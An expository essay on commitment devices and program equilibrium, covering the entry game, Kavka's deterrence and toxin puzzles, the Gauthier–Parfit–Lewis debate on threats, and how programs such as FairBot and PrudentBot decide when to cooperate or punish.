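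Player I goes left or right, and player II then responds. Without commitments, player II would take 4 after left and 2 after right, so player I goes right and each gets 2. If player II can commit first, it commits to taking 4 after left and to a response after right that gives both players 0. Player I then goes left and gets 1, while player II gets 4. Carrying out the threat after right would hurt player II too, since it would get 0 instead of 2. If player I can commit before player II, it commits to going right, and the threat comes too late to change its move. Each then gets 2, although both would have preferred the outcome that pays 3 each.

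Arieli and colleagues prove that in every two-player game of this kind, players avoid such waste if they commit to their later moves before their earlier ones, whatever the payoffs are. The outcome is efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for both players, but it can be very unequal. In the example, player II's threat succeeds and player I gets 1. With four or more players, some games have no order of commitment that works for all payoffs.

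People with the power to commit do not always use it as aggressively as the theory predicts. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, pairs of people divided 12 euros. One person proposed a split and the other stated the least they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In theory, if both players are self-interested, the proposer should keep all 12 euros. But if the responder can first make a binding and visible commitment to a minimum, the responder should demand 10. In practice, responders committed to about half of the money or a little more.

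When both people could commit simultaneously, the proposer should in theory have waited. A proposer who waits can fit the offer to the responder's demand, so waiting weakly dominates any commitment to a share above 2 euros. Proposers committed anyway, mostly to an equal split, and so did responders. In the later rounds, almost every pair reached an agreement when commitment was possible, whereas pairs without commitments still failed to agree fairly often. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these results.

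### In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the promise is what needs binding

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, punishing a defector is in the punisher's own interest, so the incumbent's difficulty does not arise. CliqueBot's author would instead want to take back the program's cooperation with its copy. The author therefore needs a commitment to keep the promise to cooperate, but not to carry out the threat to defect.

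Arieli and colleagues show this with a version of the dilemma in which the players move in turn. Two parties in a coalition vote on two laws, and both must support a law for it to pass. Each party badly wants one law and slightly prefers that the other fail. Party I votes first, on the law party II wants, and party II then votes on the law party I wants. If both laws pass, each party gets 3, and if both fail, each gets 1. If only one passes, the party that wanted it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

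Party II will vote down the second law whatever happened to the first, because it always gains 1 by doing so. Party I expects this and votes down the first law, so both laws fail. If party II instead commits to supporting the second law if party I has supported the first, party I gets 3 by supporting the first law and only 1 by voting it down, so both laws pass. Party II doesn't need to commit to any punishment, since it would vote down the second law anyway if party I had voted down the first.

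If the parties commit simultaneously, the failure of both laws is also a subgame perfect outcome. Mutual defection likewise remains an equilibrium between programs.

### Commitment that nobody has to make

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) lets players use programs or any other commitment device, meaning anything that chooses a player's action in response to the opponent's device. One example is a divorce structured as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each spouse can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates if the other spouse also has a flexible lawyer and is aggressive otherwise. A spouse can also go without a lawyer and choose to cooperate or be aggressive. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, one spouse gets the following:

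| This spouse's choice | Other spouse hires a flexible lawyer | Other spouse hires a tough lawyer | Other spouse cooperates without a lawyer | Other spouse is aggressive without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate without a lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Be aggressive without a lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the other choices, so it is weakly dominant, and if both spouses hire one, they cooperate. As in the entry game, though, dominance depends on which devices are available. If there were also a lawyer who cooperated only with spouses who had no lawyer, a spouse facing that lawyer would get 5 by being aggressive without a lawyer and only 1 by hiring a flexible one.

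Kalai and colleagues call a set of devices voluntary if each player can still choose any action unconditionally and the opponent's device cannot detect which action was chosen. Players are then free not to commit, but they are not protected from the other player's commitment. An entrant could decline to use a device and simply enter, but AlwaysFight would still fight.

They prove that every finite two-player game has a voluntary set of devices that can sustain any individually rational payoffs the players could reach with a shared lottery. The proof gives each player a device made up of a proposed agreement, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action.

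1. If the two proposed agreements are identical, the devices add the two numbers and discard the whole-number part. They use the remaining fraction to draw an outcome from the lottery in the agreement.
2. If the agreements differ, each device plays its fall-back action.

If one player picks a number at random, the fraction is random too, so the other player cannot bias the draw. In the entry game, the firms could agree to toss a coin to decide whether the entrant stays out or the incumbent accommodates its entry. The entrant would then average 1/2 and the incumbent 3/2. If the entrant proposed a different agreement, the incumbent would fall back on fighting, and the entrant would get at most 0. If the incumbent proposed a different agreement, the entrant would fall back on entering, and the incumbent would get at most 1. These threats allow the firms to sustain a compromise that shares the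 gains.

Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover lotteries of this kind, because his programs randomise independently. Kalai and colleagues show how this can lower payoffs, using a game in which each player either fights or gives way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if neither fights, both get 0. If they toss a shared coin to decide who gives way, each gets 5 on average. If they randomise independently, the most they can both get on average is 3⅛, by each fighting with probability 5/8.

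### Can a person do what the program does?

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether a rational person could make a threat like the incumbent's without a device. The main example in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) is a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because it expects spies or leaks to expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and keep them from ruling the world afterwards. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might wipe out humanity, so Kavka considers the moral case against it conclusive.

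Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. We normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, but a country's intention to retaliate also influences its enemy, whether or not the country ever acts on it. If the intention deters the enemy from attacking, the country never retaliates.

Kavka also argued that a rational and morally good person could not intend to retaliate. Rationally intending to do something partly means seeing good reason to do it, and this person would see conclusive reasons against retaliating. The defender could still make the threat credible by handing control to what Kavka called a retaliation-agent, such as a vengeful person or a machine that retaliates automatically. Failing that, defenders might have to make themselves willing to retaliate, for example through re-education. Kavka called this self-corruption and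 thought it could sometimes be morally right.

Kavka was mainly concerned with morality, but the same puzzle arises for self-interest. In the entry game, the incumbent benefits from being ready to fight, even though fighting would not be in its interest.

David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, that makes it rational to retaliate if deterrence fails. Dworkin took a similar view in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), arguing that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

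Gauthier said that nobody could consistently accept a policy of deterrence and reject the acts it required. David Lewis (1984) replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts, and each can be judged on its own merits. He saw no inconsistency in approving of the first and disapproving of the second, even if the first might cause the second.

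Lewis also considered a stronger argument on Gauthier's side, that to really intend to retaliate, you would have to make yourself want to, and it would then be rational to act on that desire. He answered that retaliating would satisfy that one desire but go against the rest of what you wanted, so it would be rational only in a minimal sense.

The best argument for Gauthier's position comes from another of Kavka's puzzles. A rich donor will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin. Kavka thought you could not form the intention, because in the morning you would have no reason to drink.

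*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes a mechanical alternative to deciding to drink the toxin. You could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. If this satisfied the donor, almost anyone would agree that it was worth doing for a million dollars. Gauthier says that it must then be rational simply to decide to drink, which earns the same money without the bad night. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin", because a conception of rationality defeats its own purpose if you need straps to get the million.

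The couch is a good analogy for a submitted program because both make the later act happen without a further decision. The argument shows that being bound to drink the toxin would be useful, which Gauthier's critics accept, but it does not show that drinking it unbound would be rational. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects the step from a rational intention to a rational act for this puzzle as well.

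By 1994, Gauthier had given up part of his defence of threats. His new test was whether carrying out a commitment leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Promises usually pass. In his example, two farmers can help each other harvest, and the one whose crops ripen first is about to move away for good. That farmer still does better by getting help and returning it than by harvesting alone.

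Threats usually fail Gauthier's test, because a player carries out a threat only after it has failed to deter. An incumbent that fights a price war gets −1, when it would have got 1 by making no threat and accommodating, so the price war fails the test. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes, since a player who keeps a promise to cooperate gets 3, compared with 1 for mutual defection.

Gauthier does allow a threat that belongs to a wider policy, as long as the policy as a whole leaves the agent better off. Suppose the incumbent operates in many markets and threatens to fight in all of them. Compared with having no policy, it gains 1 for each entrant it deters and loses 2 for each one it fights. If it has deterred eight entrants and must fight two, it is still ahead by 4, so Gauthier would allow it to fight. No policy can justify a threat so destructive that carrying it out would lose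 the agent more than the policy could ever gain. Gauthier calls this an apocalyptic threat and concludes that a rational person cannot sincerely make one.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attacks this revised position with a story about two people on a desert island. One keeps trying to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The second person's only defence is to become someone who ignores all threats, like an entrant that always enters. This works, and once saves the second person's life. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so the second person would soon be free after handing it over.

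If past benefits can justify acting on a disposition, the second person should refuse and die over a coconut. Parfit finds this absurd. Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it remains an advantage. But then it would also be rational to break a promise in secret once the other side had done its part, and Gauthier's main aim was to defend keeping promises.

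Parfit himself thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In his example, a burglar threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats cannot influence him. It is rational for him to take the drug, but the crazy things he does while drugged are irrational.

Gauthier's critics seem to have the stronger argument about threats, given how much he conceded, though he makes a better case for keeping promises. Both sides agree that a player can have good reason to bind itself in advance to an act it would later want to avoid, and this is the point that matters for program games. They disagree about whether a person who is still free to choose should go through with the act. Lewis lists automatic retaliation among the methods of deterrence that avoid the paradox, because it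 does not require anyone to intend to retaliate.

A program's author can submit threats that a rational person could not sincerely make, because the author has no decision left to make after submitting the program. Gauthier's argument against apocalyptic threats does not apply here, because it concerns a person who would have to carry out the threat later and so could not honestly intend to.

### What the commitment has to withstand

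All of this assumes that the code the opponent reads is the code that runs. Suppose the incumbent could display AlwaysFight and secretly run AlwaysAccommodate. The entrant's program can respond only to the displayed code, so the hidden program can't affect whether the entrant enters. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 either way. If it enters, the incumbent gets 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting. Accommodating therefore weakly dominates fighting again, and an entrant's author who realises this has good reason to ignore the displayed threat.

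Economists have disagreed about how much a hidden commitment can achieve. Kalai and colleagues report that Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro argued in 1985 that an agent whose instructions the other side cannot see doesn't really change the equilibrium of a game. But Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai argued in 1993 that such an agent can drastically change the payoffs if one considers only perfect equilibria.

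The other assumption is that intervening between the entrant's decision and the price war is impossible, or at least expensive enough. If the incumbent can stop its program at a cost of k, then stopping it after entry gives 1 − k, and letting it run gives −1. The incumbent will stop it if k is less than 2, so the threat is fully credible only if k is higher than that. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a bargaining experiment by Chen and co-authors in which responders chose both a demand and the cost of backing down from it. Many chose a cost too low to bind them, although proposers conceded more to binding demands.

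The entrant may also be unsure whether the incumbent can intervene at all. If it thinks there is a probability r that the incumbent can stop the program without loss, entering is worth r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1 on average. The threat keeps the entrant out only if r is at most 1/2. Rewriting the program after the entrant has read it has the same effect as stopping it, so the entrant has to allow for both.

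## What counts as provocation when the deviation is in the code?

In a repeated game, a provocation is a defection that the other player has already made. A program with a punishment clause must respond before its opponent has acted, so its author has to decide in advance which features of the opponent's code count as a provocation. A bad choice can make the program punish an opponent that would have cooperated or spare one that takes advantage of it.

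### Different text

CliqueBot treats any difference in the text as a provocation, so it punishes every defector but also many harmless programs. Oesterheld gives Filan an example with two authors. One writes a program that cooperates if the two texts are equal and otherwise defects. The other writes a program that defects if the texts differ and otherwise cooperates. The two authors had the same idea, but their programs defect against each other because the texts differ.

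An obvious fix is to compare the programs' behavior instead of their source text, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) point out in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*. Even a perfect comparison would find that CliqueBot and a copy with one extra space behave differently, because each cooperates only with its own text.

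Looser textual tests make the opposite mistake. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words but defected.

### Predicted defection

FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it also punishes cooperators whose code is too complicated to analyse within the proof limit. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives programmers a reason to write code that others can check.

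The reverse program cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects, so it makes the opposite mistake. It never exploits a cooperator, but it cooperates with any defector whose defection it can't prove. If its proofs are limited to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof doesn't fit. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

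Critch and colleagues also consider programs that try to prove conditional statements. One defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. This works against simple opponents, since the program cooperates with one that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. But two copies of it defect against each other. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. By the same kind of argument, a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects, cooperates with its own copy and with FairBot. In all these cases, a programmer does better to define compliance and punish everything else than to define provocation and cooperate with everything else.

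If two programs each cooperate exactly when the other does, that condition alone does not determine whether they cooperate or defect. Van der Hoek and colleagues study programs like these, whose actions depend directly on each other's actions, with no proof search. They call an outcome coherent if each program's condition justifies the action it takes. For this pair, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. FairBot's search for a proof selects cooperation.

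### Six programs against each other

CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The table gives the payoff to the program in the left-hand column. That program gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 if only its opponent cooperates, and 0 if only it cooperates.

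| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | CliqueBot + space | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot + space** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

CooperateBot never defects, yet it scores 0 against four of the six programs. DefectBot and PrudentBot exploit it. The two CliqueBots also score 5 against it, but only because its text differs from theirs.

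CliqueBot and FairBot can each cooperate with a suitable partner, but they each get a payoff of 1 when paired with each other. CliqueBot defects because FairBot's source text differs from its own. FairBot cannot prove that CliqueBot cooperates, so it defects too. FairBot's test therefore counts CliqueBot's defection as a provocation, even though the difference CliqueBot was punishing was harmless.

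PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column, and better against CooperateBot. Its payoffs of 3 against FairBot and against a copy of itself are the hardest to explain, because PrudentBot has to prove that each of these opponents would defect against DefectBot.

### Why PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system

PrudentBot cannot tell FairBot from CooperateBot just by how they treat it. If the axioms prove that a program cooperates with FairBot, they also prove that FairBot cooperates in return, so the program can prove that its opponent cooperates, just as it can against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues show that a program must cooperate with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot and bases its action only on whether it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. To tell the two apart, a program has to test how they treat some third program.

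PrudentBot uses DefectBot for this. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. But inconsistent axioms prove every statement, including the false one that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that no such proof exists also proves that the axioms are consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

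PrudentBot therefore uses Peano arithmetic to test how the opponent treats PrudentBot, and a stronger system, PA+1, to test how the opponent treats DefectBot. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. In PA+1, the proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot is short.

1. Peano arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, since its code does nothing else.
2. If Peano arithmetic also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent.
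3. By the extra axiom it is consistent, so it does not prove that DefectBot cooperates.
4. FairBot's search therefore fails, and FairBot defects against DefectBot.

The same steps show that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so a second PrudentBot passes the test too. Löb's theorem then implies that the two PrudentBots provably cooperate, as two FairBots do. A version of PrudentBot that used Peano arithmetic for both tests would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

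Programmers can add more consistency axioms so that the program recognises more fair opponents, but it will still miss some. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of programs like FairBot, each relying on more of these axioms than the last. Any program that uses tests like PrudentBot's and defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with any member of the series past some point.

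These results assume that programs can search without limit. Barasz and colleagues expected versions with limited searches to behave the same way, but in 2022 Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem.

### Punishing an opponent for how it treats others

How an opponent treats DefectBot is only indirect evidence of how it would respond if PrudentBot defected. If a program defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with everything else, PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 3, although defecting would have earned 5. If another program cooperates with DefectBot's exact text and otherwise acts like FairBot, PrudentBot defects against it and both get 1, although the program would have cooperated if PrudentBot had.

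Such a test can use any third program. Barasz and colleagues invent TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Against TrollBot, CooperateBot gets 3, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. Barasz and colleagues don't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but the example shows that every program provokes some possible opponent.

JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. An author can exploit this seemingly reasonable test by writing a program that cooperates with exact copies of FairBot and defects against every other program, including JustBot.

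Testing an opponent against a third program can also be fragile in the same way as comparing text. In an example from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a program simulates its opponent against a third program that inspects the opponent's text. If the opponent is εGroundedFairBot, it usually copies the third program's action, so its simulated action reveals details of how its code is written. The paper therefore excludes such third programs from its definition of a simulation-based program.

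### Would the opponent cooperate anyway?

A more direct test for PrudentBot would be to check whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. In a repeated game, a player can find this out by defecting. Oesterheld suggests playing tit for tat and perhaps defecting in round 20 to see whether the opponent reacts. A program game has only one round, and a program that does not randomise has only one possible output against a given opponent, so the test concerns a situation that the code rules out.

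The "if" of ordinary logic does not capture how an opponent would respond to a defection, because "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. When a program is in fact going to cooperate, the sentence "if this program defects, the opponent cooperates" is true even if the opponent would have punished a defection.

Oesterheld and Filan discuss a program that first looks for a proof of "if I defect, the opponent cooperates", and defects if it finds one. If not, it looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", and cooperates only if it finds one. The program exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with a copy of itself, and Oesterheld's first reaction is that it might work.

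The program fails against FairBot. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that the program cooperates with some opponent. It would then also prove "if this program defects, the opponent cooperates", because the condition is false. The program would find that proof and defect, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. Therefore, if Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, it cannot prove that the program cooperates. FairBot needs such a proof to cooperate, so it defects. The program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects too, and both get 1.

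Programs that simulate their opponents must instead choose which program the opponent faces in the simulation, and the right choice is unclear. Running the opponent against DefectBot shows how it responds to DefectBot's code, which is not the code it will read in the real game. Filan considers overwriting the place in memory where the opponent stores the result of its own simulation, but he calls this hacky and doubts that it answers the right question. The question is easier to define if programs can run each other but not read each other's code, because one can then replace every call to a program with a fixed action and see what the opponent does.

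### Should a program exploit an unconditional cooperator?

Barasz and colleagues think it obvious that a program should defect against CooperateBot. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and risk infecting others. The virus could have mutated and put this person in hospital, but it has not, so in a sense it has cooperated. Nobody would infect their friends to repay it. Many other things would count as CooperateBots if described this way.

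Filan agrees, arguing that a program that repaid every apparent cooperator, even a water bottle, would have to work out what the bottle might have done if physics were different. He adds that some tournament entrants just write bad programs, which a good program should exploit. Critch and colleagues suggest that this could also benefit others, because PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population and make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

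Oesterheld is less sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is a fault. Tit for tat also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and people consider it reasonable. He also points out that CooperateBot may be part of a plan. Its author might have chosen at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot.

FairBot gets 3 against either program. PrudentBot gets 5 against CooperateBot but only 1 against the second program, so exploiting CooperateBot gives a higher average payoff only if the author submits the second program less than half the time.

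An opponent could still cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against the second program, so the author adds a third that punishes this, then a fourth, and so on. If each program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before, the calculation is the same as for εGroundedFairBot, and an opponent gains nothing by exploiting any of them as long as ε is at most 1/3.

For a tournament, Oesterheld too would write a program that exploits CooperateBots. He guesses that perhaps 30 per cent of the entries would do nothing useful, and that very few authors would submit anything like this series. He would be more careful with a CooperateBot from someone who has published on program equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues make a similar exception. They would consider negotiating with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate in response.

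The two sides are closer than they first appear, because both care about whether somebody has made their own behaviour depend on how CooperateBot is treated. CooperateBot's code contains no information about this, so the author of an opposing program has to rely on beliefs about who wrote CooperateBot and why. An author could write a program that first judges whether its opponent had a strategic author, but Filan worries that different authors would make this judgement differently, and that the extra code would make the program harder for others to prove things about.

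### Who defected first?

With three players, a punisher may also have to work out whom to punish. In the three-player game described earlier, players 2 and 3 can each gain 5 by defecting, but a defector loses 3 for each player that punishes it. Player 1 punishes by transferring 3 units from one of them to the other, so it must choose the right target.

εGroundedFairBot's method does not extend easily to this game. If every program simulated both of the others, each simulation would start almost two new ones when ε is small, and the process might never end. Player 1's program could instead pick one player at random to simulate. But if it sees player 2 defect, player 2 may only be punishing player 3.

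Suppose player 1 simulates players 2 and 3 about equally often, and player 3 nearly always simulates player 2 and copies its action. If player 2 sometimes defects, player 3 defects about as often. Player 1 then takes 3 units from player 2 about as often as from player 3, and what it takes from player 3 goes to player 2, so the transfers cancel out. Player 2 gains 5 from each defection and on average loses only the 3 from player 3's response.

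Player 1 could simulate player 2 more often, but then player 3 could defect more safely. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that no choice of probabilities deters both players. Player 1 can deter one of them only if its probability of simulating that player exceeds its probability of simulating the other by more than 2/3, which can't be true for both.

In some games, a program does not need to work out who is to blame. The paper describes a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1 unit and each defector keeps 2. Defecting hurts both other players equally, so a program can copy a randomly chosen player, and this deters defection if ε is at most 1/3.

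For games in which blame matters, the paper's solution is to look back over several simulated steps.

1. The program goes through a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 until it reaches one below ε. The count of numbers before that one is the number of earlier steps.
2. If there are no earlier steps, the program cooperates.
3. Otherwise it simulates every player, including itself, at each earlier step. It does this by giving the simulated programs the same list with some numbers removed from the front. Programs of this kind then all stop at the same number, so the simulations end.
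4. It reads the results in order. If nobody defected, it cooperates. If someone did, players 2 and 3 defect, while player 1 takes 3 units from whoever defected first.

Here is a possible history in which player 2 defects once.

| Simulated step | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves both alone | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Leaves both alone | Defects | Cooperates |
| 3 | Takes from player 2 | Cooperates | Defects |

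A program that sees all three steps can tell that player 2 started it, but if it saw only step 3, it would blame player 3 for carrying out the agreed punishment.

Suppose player 2 defects with probability q. Each of the others sees a defection in its simulations with probability at least (1 − ε)q. Player 2 gains 5 when it defects and loses 3 for each of the two punishments, so its average gain is at most

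5q − 6(1 − ε)q.

The upper bound on player 2's average gain from defecting is zero or less if ε is at most 1/6. At ε = 0.1, defecting lowers player 2's average payoff by at least 0.4q. At ε = 0.2, the bound is positive, so it no longer guarantees deterrence.

### Hidden randomness

These programs can each use a separate list of random numbers. The payoffs in this game are sums of separate contributions from each player, so it makes no difference whether the two punishments coincide. In other games they must coincide, and a player can then use private randomness to escape punishment.

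*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* illustrates this with three pirates sharing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 regardless of what the third does, but a single lawyer does not help against a defector.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using private random numbers. Each of the other two detects this in its own simulations with probability at most 3/4. Since they detect it independently, both hire a lawyer at most 9 times in 16, and pirate 1 averages at least 10.75. If the others defect when they detect it, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

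Oesterheld describes the result as each program acting on a fiction. In one program's simulation, two players join forces against the defector, while in the other's everyone cooperates, so only one of the two programs punishes in the real game.

If the programs have a shared list of random numbers, they all see the same simulated history and can punish together. But a player's program might also read a private list, which the paper's programs treat as a provocation in itself. When a simulated program reads its private random numbers, the simulation returns a special mark instead of an action, and the other programs can respond to the mark by punishing the player.

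Some harmless programs fail this test and get punished. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program's output depends on its private random numbers, so the test only checks whether the program reads them, and a program that reads one but ignores it fails.

Oesterheld tells Filan that it makes sense to treat hidden randomness with suspicion in some cases, but that it can also have a good use. A thief might choose at random which of 20 resources to steal, when the others can stop the theft only by guarding the right one. But a player choosing a password has good reason to keep the choice unpredictable. If the players had only shared random numbers, everyone could work out the password, and the agreement would have to punish anyone who used it. Oesterheld thinks one might allow private randomness in games where it can do no harm.

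The problem of blame also arises here. If one player punishes another for using private randomness, a third player must be able to tell that this is punishment and not a new defection.

### How much punishment does a small deviation deserve?

Most of the tests so far have had two results, pass or fail. But a program can cooperate 95 per cent of the time, and Oesterheld says it is unclear how severely others should respond to 5 per cent more defection.

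In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one can at least calculate how much punishment is enough. Suppose the opponent defects with probability x, and the punisher independently defects with probability z in response. The opponent's average payoff is

(1 − z)(3 + 2x) + zx.

A program that defects with probability x gets no more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating if the punisher's probability of defecting, z, is at least 2x/(3 + x). If the program always defects (x = 1), the punisher must defect half the time. If it defects 5 per cent of the time (x = 0.05), the punisher needs to defect only about 3.3 per cent of the time.

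εGroundedFairBot comes close to this minimum. With ε = 0.1, it defects 4.5 per cent of the time against such an opponent, whose average payoff falls from 3 to about 2.96. FairBot defects every time, because it cannot prove that the opponent cooperates. The opponent then averages 0.05. Both responses deter the deviation, but FairBot's is about thirty times as severe as it needs to be.

An author can also allow some defection before punishing. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. With q = 0.95, two copies both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time. But an opponent can gain by using this allowance. One that always cooperates gets 2.85 on average, while one that independently defects 5 per cent of the time gets about 2.95.

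In games with more actions, deviations can also differ in kind. Critch and colleagues add a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting than defection and does more harm. A sensible program might try for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection if that fails, and encroach only as a last resort. How to write such a program with limited proof searches is a problem they left open, because the second search has to depend on the failure of the first.

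Oesterheld raises the further difficulty that, in games with several ways to cooperate, the opponent might offer one that favours itself. One response is to stay fairly cooperative but punish just enough to make the bias unprofitable. Whether such an offer counts as provocation then depends on which division of the gains the punisher considers acceptable.

### Codes of conduct and imperfect signals

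All these tests assume that programs can read or run each other exactly. *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, by Block and Levine, studies players who only get signals about each other's codes. Each player commits to a code of conduct, a complete description of how the player will play and how the opponents should play. Each then receives a private signal about the others' codes and responds as their own code specifies. Players can thus reward others for following the same code and punish them for following a different one, without comparing any text. Block and Levine apply the theory to games that people play through computer programs.

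The signal does not have to be very accurate to deter deviation. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma each player cooperates unless a signal indicates that the other is running different code. The signal detects different code with probability a and never gives a false alarm. A player who switches to constant defection gets 5 − 4a on average, compared with 3 for following the code, so the threat deters this player if a is at least 1/2. False alarms harm players who comply and raise the value of a needed for deterrence. If each player independently gets a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, a has to be about 0.53.

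In *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (2015), Block and Levine study repeated games in which players also observe each other's actions imperfectly and privately. They prove a result close to the folk theorem that holds even when players have only weak information about an opponent's intentions.

With several players, some may get informative signals while others learn nothing. For this case, Block and Levine let the players send public messages. They prove a folk theorem in which informed players report truthfully in equilibrium, so a player who saw nothing can still join in the punishment.

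## Do harsher threats cost anything if they are never carried out?

FairBot punishes an opponent that defects 5 per cent of the time far more harshly than it needs to. This is not obviously a fault. If the threat works, nobody triggers the punishment, so its severity does not affect what anyone receives.

### The argument that severity is free

Suppose a group of programs gives each player a payoff of v when everyone complies, and holds any player who submits a different program to a payoff of at most m. The threat deters deviation if m is no greater than v. A harsher punishment lowers m but leaves v unchanged, because the programs carry it out only when someone deviates. The harshest threat therefore deters at least as well as any other, without reducing the payoffs when everyone complies.

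Tennenholtz relies on this reasoning to deal with bugs. He assumes that a player who submits a program with a syntax error receives some "highly negative payoff". Since nobody would choose to submit such a program, the assumption doesn't affect his results, and he doesn't need to say how negative the payoff is.

The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2005) make a similar argument in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* about rules that punish people only if they fall short of some standard of behaviour. If the threat of punishment makes everyone meet the standard, the state can threaten both the largest possible fine and the longest possible prison sentence, "since neither sanction is actually imposed". It can then spend less on catching people.

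### What limits severity in a repeated game

In a repeated game, players can't simply choose the worst punishment they can think of, because "it must also be in the interest of the punishers to punish" (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986, *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*).

In one example, a player who punishes gets −2 in each round, while the player being punished gets 0. The punisher will go through with this only under threat of something worse. But whoever carries out that second punishment also suffers, so they need a still heavier threat, and so on. If players discount the future, the threats can't keep getting heavier, because lengthening a punishment adds only rounds too distant to matter much.

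Fudenberg and Maskin solve the problem for two players by having them punish each other simultaneously for a fixed number of rounds. In the example, each player gets −1 per round during the punishment. If either player stops early, the count restarts, so accepting the punishment is the quickest way back to normal play.

With three or more players, mutual punishment of this kind may be impossible. Fudenberg and Maskin instead have the other players punish the deviator for long enough to cancel its gain, and then receive slightly more than they would have otherwise. This works only if the game lets the players reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator.

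Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, identifies the harshest credible punishment for each player as the subgame perfect equilibrium that is worst for that player. The same punishment can follow any deviation by that player, however small. If the player refuses to go along with the punishment, the others restart it. A full set of strategies for n players therefore needs only n + 1 paths of play, one for normal play and one to punish each player.

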